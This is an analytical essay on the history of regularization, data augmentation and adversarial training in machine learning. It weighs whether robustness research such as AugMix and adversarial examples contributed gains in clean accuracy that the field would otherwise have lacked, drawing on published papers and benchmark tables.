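Robust optimization is a branch of applied mathematics that looks for the solution that does best under the worst allowed errors in the data. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, applied it to linear regression. The task is to choose weights $w$ so that $Aw$ comes close to $b$, where each row of $A$ holds the inputs for one example and $b$ holds the targets. Suppose the true data are $A + \Delta A$ and $b + \Delta b$, and we know only that the errors have a combined size of at most $\rho$ (the square root of the sum of their squares). Then for any $w$,

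$$\max_{\lVert[\Delta A\;\Delta b]\rVert_F \le \rho} \lVert (A+\Delta A)w - (b+\Delta b)\rVert = \lVert Aw-b\rVert + \rho\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2+1}.$$

The errors can change the misfit by at most the second term on the right, and they reach that limit if they all push the misfit further in the direction it already points. Guarding against the worst case therefore means penalizing large weights. El Ghaoui and Lebret interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularization, with the advantage that the size of the errors determines how strong the penalty should be.

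*Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) puts separate limits $\eta$ and $\eta_b$ on the errors in $A$ and $b$. The worst misfit is then $\lVert Aw-b\rVert + \eta\lVert w\rVert + \eta_b$. With weights $(3,4)$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the penalty on the weights is 0.5. Weight decay squares these lengths, so its objective is different, but it usually gives the same best weights when its strength is $\eta\lVert Aw-b\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$, calculated at the solution. The exceptions are when the errors may be so large that the safest weights are all zero, or when the weights can fit the recorded data perfectly.

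While preparing their paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues learned that El Ghaoui and Lebret had independently solved a similar problem. Both teams started from worst-case errors, so their independent discoveries don't show how soon someone interested in generalization would have found the penalty. We know that from the dates, since statisticians had long used the squared penalty under the name ridge regression.

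The corresponding result for classification came from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine, or SVM, in its basic form separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its *hinge loss* is zero for an example that is comfortably on the correct side and grows steadily as the example moves the other way. Let an adversary move the training inputs $x_i$ by $\delta_i$, with a total budget of $c$ for all the movements together. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and an offset $a$,

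$$\max_{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le c}\; \sum_i \max\big[1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+a),\,0\big] = c\lVert w\rVert + \sum_i \max\big[1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i+a),\,0\big].$$

The right side is an SVM with a standard penalty on its weights. (Using the squared length of $w$ instead gives the same family of solutions at different penalty strengths.) The equality requires that no flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Some example is then on the wrong side, and the adversary can raise the loss by exactly $c\lVert w\rVert$ by using the whole budget on it. If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget before the loss starts to rise, so the right side is only an upper bound. The examples also share a single budget. If each of the $m$ examples had its own budget of $c$, the penalty could be as large as $mc\lVert w\rVert$, which is far too cautious.

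These equivalences make a discovery more likely because people with different goals can arrive at the same formula. Suppose generalization researchers and robustness researchers would each find a penalty at a rate of 0.5 times a year. The average wait for the first discovery would be one year, rising to only two years without robustness research. If only robustness researchers had been looking for a technique, it might never have appeared without them.

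But a proof that robustness and regularization are equivalent is no evidence that anyone was pursuing both. SVMs with weight penalties were in use by the mid-1990s, but the equivalence was not found until 2008, when Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis also noticed it. Several groups worked on robust classifiers in between. According to Xu and colleagues, most of them did not try to connect robustness with regularization, and instead added robustness to a classifier that already had a penalty. A 2004 paper by Bhattacharyya did relate a robust classifier to the SVM with a penalty, but it used a non-standard loss that was hard to interpret. The equivalences are also narrow. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (Bertsimas and Copenhaver, 2014) works out exactly which combinations of loss, penalty and allowed error make the two problems the same in linear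 regression. None of these exact results covers deep networks, where adversarial training implies a gradient penalty only approximately.

Robust optimization could still have contributed something new to generalization. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the standard penalty amounts to assuming equal disturbance in every direction, and suggested designing other penalties by studying how the data vary. Better generalization from those new penalties would count as spillover from robustness research, but the penalty they had explained was already standard.

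### Deleted features, denoising and dropout

In one case, a robustness paper did come before a famous generalization technique. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced in 2012, turns off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) had already trained classifiers to cope with missing inputs. Their aim throughout was robustness to problems such as spammers changing their vocabulary, camera pixels dying and sensors failing.

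Their adversary could set up to $K$ features of each example to zero, and chose those that most supported the correct answer. The classifier then had to minimize its hinge loss on the remaining features. Given a handwritten 5, for instance, the adversary removed the pixels that distinguished it from a 3. This stopped the classifier from relying on a few very informative features, which is close to the usual explanation of why dropout works.

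Globerson and Roweis also found that their classifier, trained on 50 emails from a public spam collection, made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when nothing had been deleted from the test emails. They suggested that the SVM was overfitting, or that the nature of the emails changed over the course of the collection. Either way, their robustness method raised clean accuracy several years before dropout.

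They considered deleting features at random, as dropout does, but set the idea aside because random deletion "may not be a correct model of the deletion statistics". That was a sensible reason for someone worried about spammers, but someone who only wanted better generalization would not have cared whether the deletions were realistic. They seem to have passed over the version that later spread because they were aiming for robustness.

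Their method would have been hard to use in a large network anyway. It needed a separate set of variables for every example, and they considered it feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each. It also applied only to linear classifiers, whereas dropout mainly acts on a network's hidden units, the ones between its inputs and outputs.

The inventors of dropout could easily have known of this work, since Roweis was in Hinton's department in 2006, but the evidence that it influenced them is weak. In their 2014 account of dropout, Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues cited it as an alternative in which an adversary picks what to drop, and noted that it did not deal with hidden units. They said that a motivation for dropout came from a theory about sexual reproduction, in which genes have to be useful alongside a random set of other genes. The citation came two years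 after the invention and reads more like a comparison than an acknowledgement of influence. Other researchers did borrow the scenario of failing sensors. Some gave it as one reason to train linear classifiers with randomly deleted features, but they also wanted higher accuracy on ordinary documents, where a relevant word is often missing because the writer used a synonym.

Srivastava and colleagues placed dropout closer to another predecessor, the *denoising autoencoder*, which Pascal Vincent and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced in 2008 in a paper on "robust features". Vincent's team set a random part of each input to zero and trained a network to reconstruct the original. To fill in the missing part, the network had to learn how the parts of an image depend on each other. The team then used what the network had learned as the starting point for a classifier.

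The word "robust" is misleading here, because Vincent and colleagues wanted representations that would help with classification, not a way to protect a deployed system from damaged inputs. They took stability under partial destruction of the input as a sign that a representation had captured something real about the data. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* notes that their method uses the same principle as Sietsma and Dow's noise, so it also had roots in generalization research. The study of corrupted inputs therefore probably influenced dropout, but there is little sign that concern about reliability or security did.

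### What research on corruptions added in 2019 and 2020

By 2019 researchers could use standard collections of corrupted images, such as ImageNet-C, to measure the effect of training with noise. Adding noise to the whole image made networks more robust to noise but often lowered clean accuracy. Cutout, a 2017 technique that blanks out a square patch of each training image, tended to do the reverse. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) tried to get both improvements by adding noise only inside a random square.

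The table gives their results for three networks. The corruption error is the average error on corrupted images divided by that of a plainly trained reference network, so lower is better.

| Network and data | Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | plain | 96.2% | 1.000 |
| | noise everywhere | 94.1% | 0.887 |
| | Cutout | 97.0% | 1.002 |
| | noise in a patch | 96.6% | 0.797 |
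| ResNet-50, ImageNet | plain | 76.4% | 1.000 |
| | noise everywhere | 75.6% | 0.898 |
| | Cutout | 76.2% | 1.007 |
| | noise in a patch | 76.0% | 0.872 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | plain | 78.6% | 0.881 |
| | noise everywhere | 78.7% | 0.795 |
| | Cutout | 78.6% | 0.874 |
| | noise in a patch | 78.7% | 0.736 |

The patches clearly improved robustness. They also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 points, but Cutout, which was two years older, raised it by 0.8. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points for the smaller network and rose by 0.1 for the larger one. Other settings might have given higher clean accuracy, because Lopes and colleagues chose the most noise-resistant settings that kept it above a floor (76.0% for ResNet-50). Still, these results don't suggest a large gain that the field would otherwise have missed.

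Two other results from Lopes and colleagues are more favourable to spillover. Adding noise patches to AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image transformations, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3%, so the patches contributed something that a strong substitute did not. In object detection, where a network has to locate things in a picture as well as name them, the patches raised the standard score on clean images from 33.2 to 34.2, while noise over the whole image lowered it to 29.3. Lopes and colleagues compared the patches only with plain training and whole-image noise on this task, so the gain of 1.0 is an upper limit on what the field would have lacked without the patches.

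Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, returned to adding noise to the whole image and found that earlier researchers had underestimated it. They started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, added noise to only half of the images in each batch, and tuned the noise level carefully. They also trained a small network to generate the most harmful noise it could, with the noise in each pixel independent of the others and its total size fixed, and then trained the classifier and the generator against each other.

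| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Same, without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |

Training with ordinary Gaussian noise, the kind Bishop had analysed 25 years before, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10.2 points. Some of this gain was expected because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, but accuracy also rose by 4.8 points on blur, weather and other corruptions that the network had not trained on. The adversarial generator added a little more. Rusak and colleagues had kept half of every batch clean to protect accuracy on clean images, and it barely changed. AugMix had a clean accuracy of 77.5% in the same comparison, so the disputed capability gains are more likely to come from that kind of augmentation than from noise.

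Robustness research deserves very little credit for the gains in ordinary accuracy that came from noise and random transformations. Without any of the modern work on corruptions and attacks, the field would still have had tangent vectors, distorted digits, noisy inputs and very probably dropout. It might have lacked a few tenths of a point on ImageNet and up to a point in object detection, both from noise patches. Even those gains might have come soon anyway, because Ekin Cubuk, who helped invent the patches, had also led the work on AutoAugment and would probably have kept looking for better augmentations without any interest in corrupted images. Denoising autoencoders are the main reason for doubt, because they came before dropout, which was an important technique. Counting them as robustness research would raise the estimate, but the only basis for doing so is the word "robust" in the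 title of a paper about learning better representations.

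## Masking, blending and automatically chosen augmentations

Between 2017 and 2021, new augmentations raised the clean accuracy of a standard ImageNet classifier by one to two points, more than training with noise had. Some hide part of each training image, some blend two images, and others apply randomly chosen edits such as rotations and colour changes. AugMix, one candidate for capabilities spillover, combines random edits with blending. It came out in December 2019, so its counterfactual gain depends on how accurate classifiers already were and what researchers found soon afterwards.

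### Hiding part of the image

Cutout and Random Erasing, two nearly identical techniques, both appeared in August 2017. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) put a square of zeros at a random place in each training image. For CIFAR-10, the square was 16 pixels wide, half the width of the image. It could extend past the image's edge, which left some images mostly visible. In *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) left about half of the images unchanged and covered between 2% and 40% of each remaining image with a rectangle of random pixel values.

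On CIFAR-10, with the same Wide-ResNet design, Cutout reduced test error from 3.87% to 3.08%, and Random Erasing reduced it from 3.80% to 3.08%. The two teams seem to have worked independently. Zhong and colleagues did not cite Cutout, and DeVries and Taylor wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had used the removal of whole regions directly in supervised training.

Both teams wanted to reduce overfitting and to prepare networks for partly hidden objects. DeVries and Taylor called the second aim their main motivation. Coping with hidden objects is a kind of robustness, so masking could be credited to robustness research under a broad definition. But objects often hide one another in ordinary photographs, and Zhong and colleagues treated the problem as one of generalization. They also tested networks on images half covered by random pixels, where the error was 56.4% with Random Erasing and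 75.0% without it. They cited no work on adversarial examples. The most closely related methods that DeVries and Taylor discussed were dropout, denoising autoencoders and a similar network that learns to fill in missing regions of an image.

DeVries and Taylor's first version was closer to an attack. It covered the part of the image to which the network responded most strongly, much as Globerson and Roweis had deleted the most informative features. Random squares worked just as well and were simpler, so they dropped the targeting. Zhong and colleagues found something similar in object detection. An earlier method, which trained an adversary to hide the parts of an object whose loss most hurt detection, had raised the standard score from 69.1 to 71.0. Random rectangles raised it to 71.5. In both cases, masks designed for the worst case improved accuracy no more than random ones.

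Masking helped less on large photographs. In the experiments by Lopes and colleagues, Cutout slightly lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Blending two images

In October 2017, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of two images, with the labels averaged in the same proportion. Write each label $y$ as a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Two random training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ then give a new one:

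$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, whose values lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the setting for ResNet-50, most draws are close to 0 or 1, so most blends look like one photograph with a faint trace of another.

Suppose the first image shows a cat, the second shows a dog, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes $0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 100 = 170$. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog, and the loss is

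$$-0.7 \ln p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \ln p_{\text{dog}}.$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network also gives the cat 70% and the dog 30%. If it gives the cat 99% and the dog 1%, the loss is 1.39. Training therefore discourages confident answers on images that lie between two examples.

Mixup is connected to research on adversarial examples. Its inventors wanted to reduce memorization and sensitivity to adversarial examples, and one of them, Moustapha Cisse, had co-written a paper on a defence against such examples earlier that year. But mixup turned out to be much better for clean accuracy than for defence. It reduced a ResNet-101's error under a one-step attack from 90.7% to 75.2%, but under a ten-step attack only from 99.9% to 99.6%. It raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 77.9% with 200 passes through the training data, though by only 0.2 points with 90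 passes.

Similar work in Tokyo weakens the case for counting mixup as spillover. Yuji Tokozume, Yoshitaka Ushiku and Tatsuya Harada had already trained networks on mixtures of two sounds, and then tried the same thing with pictures. Their paper *Between-class Learning for Image Classification* (2017) mixes two images from different classes in a random ratio and trains the network to output the ratio. The simpler version of their method is the same as mixup with $\alpha = 1$, which makes every ratio equally likely, except that mixup can also pair images of the same class. Their aim was better generalization. The paper dates from November 2017, but according to a footnote, they had presented results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on 26 July, three months before mixup appeared on 25 October.

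The two techniques also performed about equally well. Both teams trained ResNeXt-101, a large network whose designers had reported 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet. It reached 80.2% with mixup after 90 passes through the training data and 80.1% with Between-Class learning after 100.

In January 2018, Inoue, at IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo, proposed a further variant called SamplePairing. *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (Inoue, 2018) averaged two images equally and kept only the first one's label. The same two images can also come up in the opposite order, so over many passes their average gets each label equally often. On average, this trains the network in the same way as a blended label. (Inoue credited Ferenc Huszár with a similar observation about mixup.) When Zhang and colleagues blended images without blending labels, the error on CIFAR-10 was 5.17%,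 against 4.24% for mixup. However, they always kept the label of the image with the larger share, so their labels did not average out in this way.

Inoue wanted to reduce overfitting, especially when data are scarce. With only 100 CIFAR-10 images per class, SamplePairing reduced error from 43.1% to 31.0%. On the full ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of an older network, GoogLeNet, from 66.5% to 71.0%.

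According to Inoue, the teams worked entirely independently and had originally sent their papers to the same conference, ICLR 2018. Under the Poisson model of multiple discovery, three such discoveries suggest that the idea was unlikely to stay undiscovered for long. But two of the groups worked in the same city, and the July results were public, so the teams may not have been fully independent. Inoue's paper and the mixup paper also both cite SMOTE, a 2002 method from outside robustness research that creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between similar ones.

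If nobody had been interested in adversarial examples, the field might have lacked mixup, but it would still have had Between-Class learning, with no delay. The two methods differed by about 0.1 points on the one network that both teams tried.

### Letting a search, or chance, pick the edits

In 2018 most people still trained ImageNet classifiers with the crops, flips and colour shifts that AlexNet had used in 2012. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) noted this neglect in *AutoAugment* and searched automatically for a better *policy*, a set of instructions for editing training images. The search chose from 16 edits, including rotation, shearing, inversion, brightness changes, Cutout and the then four-month-old SamplePairing.

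Each policy had five parts, and each part applied two edits in sequence. With 10 possible strengths and 11 possible probabilities for every edit, there were

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

policies. A controller network proposed about 15,000 of them for each dataset. A small classifier trained on each proposal, and its accuracy on held-out images served as the controller's reward. The search took about 5,000 hours of graphics-processor time for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was the only goal, and AutoAugment came out in May 2018, before the ImageNet-C paper.

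The search soon took much less computation. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) learned more efficiently which edits to use at each stage of training. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) picked the edits at random and tuned only two numbers: how many edits to apply and how strongly. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, March 2021) removed the tuning as well, applying one random edit at a random strength to each image.

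The table gives clean accuracy from the paper that introduced each technique. The CIFAR-10 network is the Wide-ResNet, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Technique | First public | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | – | 96.1–96.2% | 76.1–77.2% |
| Cutout | August 2017 | 96.9% | – |
| Random Erasing | August 2017 | 96.9% | – |
| mixup | October 2017 | 97.3% | 77.9% |
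| AutoAugment | May 2018 | 97.4% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | September 2019 | 97.3% | 77.6% |
| AugMix | December 2019 | – | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | March 2021 | 97.5% | 78.1% |

From mixup onwards, all the techniques are within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on ImageNet. Cutout contributed to the CIFAR-10 results for AutoAugment and RandAugment. The set-ups differed, so the order within these ranges means little. Müller and Hutter made a more controlled comparison by rerunning several of the automatic methods in their own code. They concluded that much of the research on automatic augmentation had stagnated.

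The size of the gain is also less certain than it looks. AutoAugment's 1.3-point gain on ImageNet is measured against a plain ResNet-50 at 76.3%, a figure Cubuk and colleagues took from an earlier paper. Müller and Hutter trained their own plain ResNet-50 and got 77.2%, 0.4 points below AutoAugment. Longer training alone may not explain the higher baseline, because plain training did no better with 200 passes than with 90 in the mixup experiments. But something in the set-up added almost a point, and some papers may have credited that to augmentation.

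By 2021, researchers were changing many parts of training at once. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) used RandAugment, longer training and label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, in its early experiments. It also lowered the weight decay to improve performance. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) combined newer optimization methods with newer augmentations and got 80.4% from an unmodified ResNet-50 without extra data, about four points above the usual 76.3%. That gain came from the whole recipe, so it is a generous upper limit on what all these augmentations contributed together.

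### How AugMix works

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) came from researchers at DeepMind and Google, including Cubuk and Zoph. Its stated motive was robustness. The researchers wanted classifiers to cope with corruptions not seen in training and to indicate when they were likely to be wrong, and they called reliability "a necessity for models deployed in safety-critical environments".

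The method starts by making three altered copies of a training image. Each copy goes through a chain of one to three random edits, such as a rotation followed by a shear. A long chain of edits can make an image unrecognizable, so AugMix blends the three copies, using random weights that add up to 1. It then blends the result with the original. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the copies and $m$ is another random weight, the final image is

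$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_3 c_3).$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m = 0.4$, the final image is 40% original, 30% first copy, 18% second copy and 12% third copy. All four show the same object, so the label stays the same, unlike in mixup.

AugMix makes two such images, and the network predicts class probabilities for both of them and for the original. Call these predictions $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_0$, and their average $M$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the three disagree:

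$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\,\sum_{\text{classes } c} p_i(c)\,\ln\frac{p_i(c)}{M(c)}.$$

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original image and one altered version, but 0.6 for a second altered version, with the remaining probability on "cat" each time. The average for "dog" is 0.8, and the divergence is about 0.06. The divergence would be zero if all three predictions were the same. Training minimizes the ordinary loss on the original image plus a multiple of this divergence. A term like this is called a *consistency loss* because it rewards similar predictions for different versions of an image.

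Most of AugMix's ingredients already existed. Its edits came from AutoAugment, and mixup had made weighted averages of images familiar. Consistency losses were also older. Hendrycks and colleagues cited work on them from 2014, 2016 and 2018, and another example is virtual adversarial training, which penalizes changes in the prediction under a worst-case perturbation. AugMix added the blending of several chains of edits from one image and the comparison of three predictions at once.

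Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of their method reduced a Wide-ResNet's error on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. Plain training gave an error of 26.9%. Random chains of edits alone reduced it to 17.0%, blending the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss reduced it to 11.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from random edits of the kind that AutoAugment had made popular. Blending and the consistency loss accounted for the other 5.8 points, a substantial gain in robustness.

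### Clean accuracy against a mainstream baseline

The ImageNet results for AugMix look like spillover if AugMix is compared with plain training. The corruption error in this table is relative to AlexNet's, so 100 means the same error as AlexNet.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 76.1% | 80.6 |
| random AutoAugment edits | 76.4% | 76.1 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 77.2% | 72.7 |
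| AugMix | 77.6% | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylized images | 74.8% | 64.9 |

AugMix beat plain training by 1.5 points of clean accuracy, but it beat a reduced version of AutoAugment by only 0.4. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the edits that resembled the test corruptions, such as changes of brightness and contrast, to make a fair test of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. AutoAugment's best ImageNet policies had consisted mainly of colour edits, so the reduced version was probably weaker than the original. The full AutoAugment had reached 77.6% in its own paper, and RandAugment had reached the same figure, so AugMix showed no gain in clean accuracy over either.

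Lopes and colleagues had measured a lower figure for AutoAugment, 77.0%, which would put AugMix 0.6 points ahead. AugMix shows no sign of an advantage on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy there, averaged over four networks, was 94.6% with plain training, 94.9% with AugMix, 95.0% with the reduced AutoAugment and 95.1% with Cutout.

Later robustness augmentations show a similar pattern. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through a second network, such as one that sharpens images, while randomly disturbing that network's weights and signals. The photograph comes out distorted but recognizable. The tests covered 200 ImageNet classes and used both ordinary photographs and "renditions" such as paintings, toys and embroidery.

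| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| plain ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |
| larger network (ResNet-152) | 93.2% | 41.3% |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix gave by far the best results on renditions but slightly worse results than plain training on clean images. On the full ImageNet, adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduced corruption error from 60.4 to 53.6 but also reduced clean accuracy from 76.7% to 75.8%. People who wanted only clean accuracy had little reason to use both. They could get higher accuracy from a larger network, although it would take more compute to run.

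In December 2021, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues published *PixMix*, a method that blends training images with fractals and with the patterns that most strongly activate individual units of a network. They wanted one method that would improve several safety measures together, including robustness, reliable confidence and the detection of unfamiliar objects. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error was 50.0% with ordinary augmentation, 47.0% with AutoAugment, 35.4% with AugMix without its consistency loss, and 30.5% with PixMix. They reported that PixMix also improves clean accuracy, but Wightman and colleagues had already published their recipe for training ResNet-50 to 80.4% accuracy, so anyone who wanted clean accuracy had a strong alternative.

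### Would accuracy researchers have found these gains anyway?

The publication dates are evidence that these gains would have happened without robustness research. Two teams published masking in the same month, and three came up with blending within about half a year. These ideas were also easy to try, since mixup takes only a few lines of code. After AutoAugment showed that combinations of edits could help, other researchers quickly found ways to choose them with less compute.

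The neglect that Cubuk and colleagues noticed is a reason for some caution, because it shows that easy ideas can be overlooked for years. Masking or blending ImageNet photographs was technically possible in 2012, but for about five years most people worked on network architectures instead. However, the people who ended this neglect were mostly trying to reduce overfitting or raise accuracy, and they drew on dropout, SMOTE and the automatic design of networks. AutoAugment has one possible link to robustness, since Cubuk and Zoph had co-written a paper on adversarial examples in 2017. But AutoAugment cites that paper only among examples of automatic network design, which is weak evidence that an interest in robustness led to AutoAugment.

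Without AugMix, the field would have lost at most roughly 0.75 point-years of clean accuracy on ImageNet. This limit uses the larger estimate of AugMix's advantage, 0.6 points, and assumes that nobody would have closed the gap until TrivialAugment appeared 15 months later ($0.6 \times 1.25 = 0.75$). The loss would probably have been close to zero, since AutoAugment and RandAugment had matched AugMix in their own papers and mixup had reached 77.9% two years earlier.

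This estimate assumes that AugMix was an alternative to the mainstream techniques rather than an addition to them. If it had raised accuracy further on top of RandAugment, the loss would be larger. The available results suggest that AugMix does not combine well with other techniques. Clean accuracy fell when it was combined with DeepAugment, and adding it to mixup gave an error of 13.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, worse than AugMix alone. Neither experiment is a direct test, which would compare a full RandAugment recipe with and without AugMix.

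Removing the whole research line would also remove DeepAugment, PixMix, ImageNet-C and perhaps mixup. The field would still have had Cutout, Random Erasing, Between-Class learning, SamplePairing, AutoAugment, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, which seem enough to produce nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy.

Without robustness research, robustness itself would have suffered more than capabilities. ImageNet-C gave researchers a reason to look for augmentations that help with unfamiliar image corruptions, and AugMix was clearly better at this than the mainstream alternatives. But some of the robustness gains came from work aimed at accuracy. The reduced AutoAugment, whose policies were found by searching for accuracy, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.2 points by which AugMix improved the corruption error on ImageNet. Cubuk and colleagues also noted in the RandAugment paper that policies tuned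 for accuracy had improved robustness to common corruptions.

The consistency loss is the part of AugMix that can most plausibly be credited to robustness research, because two of the three earlier papers that Hendrycks and colleagues cited for it were about robustness. According to the PixMix paper, the loss needs at least three times the memory for each batch of images, and Hendrycks and colleagues left it out when they compared AugMix with PixMix. The extra memory probably made it less attractive to people who wanted only clean accuracy.

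*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared how AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix and DeepAugment affect robustness, so all four were still in use as research baselines in 2025. Their use in research is little evidence of which ones developers use to train commercial models. They probably affect accuracy less in models trained on very large datasets. When Cubuk and colleagues tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, it reduced a Wide-ResNet's error by 4.7 points with 4,000 training images but only 1.3 points with the full 50,000, and they expected the benefit to keep shrinking as datasets grew.

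## Adversarial perturbation of inputs and weights

Generalization researchers used noise, crops and blended images before robustness researchers did, or at the same time. The search for the most harmful small change is more closely tied to robustness research, so if any gain in clean accuracy needed that research, it probably came from this search. Researchers have applied it to the inputs of deep networks since 2013 and to their weights since 2020.

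### Adversarial examples on handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify any image they tried by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. They wanted to understand what networks learn, not to protect a system from attackers. They also saw searching for these altered images, which they called *adversarial examples*, as a better kind of data augmentation. They argued that random distortions explore the surroundings of an image inefficiently because they don't adapt to the network's weaknesses. They compared their idea to hard-negative mining, an established practice in computer vision of finding the examples that a model gets wrong and training on them more.

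"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested training on adversarial examples using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A small network had a test error of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. With weight decay and a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples, the error fell below 1.2%. The error improved only when the signals inside the network were perturbed as well as the pixels. Generating the adversarial examples was slow because each one needed its own optimization.

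Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it cheap. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Half of the training loss then came from the clean image and half from the perturbed one. On a network that already used dropout, this reduced the MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten test images. Goodfellow and colleagues next enlarged the network's layers from 240 units to 1,600. The larger network overfitted with plain training and had an error of 1.14%, but with adversarial training its error averaged 0.782% over five runs.

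The reported gain is therefore 0.36 percentage points against the same large network and 0.16 points against the better small one. It almost disappears against the best substitute, the 0.79% error that Srivastava and colleagues had reached by applying dropout to a network first trained on the digits without their labels. Goodfellow and colleagues called the two results statistically indistinguishable. Adversarial training did greatly improve robustness, cutting the error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

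Goodfellow and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why adversarial examples exist. They blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. They ended their abstract by reporting lower error on clean digits. Both papers might well have appeared even if nobody had cared about security or advanced AI.

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

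For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta\cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \ell(x).$$

The worst allowed change is the one that makes $\delta \cdot g$ as large as possible. If the cap applies to each pixel separately, the adversary moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ and gains $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If the cap applies to the overall length of the change, the adversary moves straight along $g$ and gains $\varepsilon$ times the length of $g$. Both are cases of a general rule,

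$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_*$, the *dual norm*, is the largest value of $\delta\cdot g$ for a change of size 1. With two pixels, $g = (3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the per-pixel adversary chooses $(0.1,-0.1)$ and adds 0.7 to the loss. The other adversary chooses $(0.06,-0.08)$ and adds 0.5.

Adversarial training with small perturbations approximately penalizes how steeply the loss changes with the input, and generalization researchers had such a penalty 22 years before Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Drucker and Le Cun's *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), followed by a journal version in 1992, added a term to the loss that discourages the output from changing when the input changes slightly. The method is called *double backpropagation* because backpropagation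 is the usual procedure for computing gradients, and training on a gradient penalty requires a second pass of it. Le Cun had also helped develop Tangent Prop, which penalizes sensitivity to chosen changes such as rotation, whereas double backpropagation penalizes sensitivity to changes in every direction.

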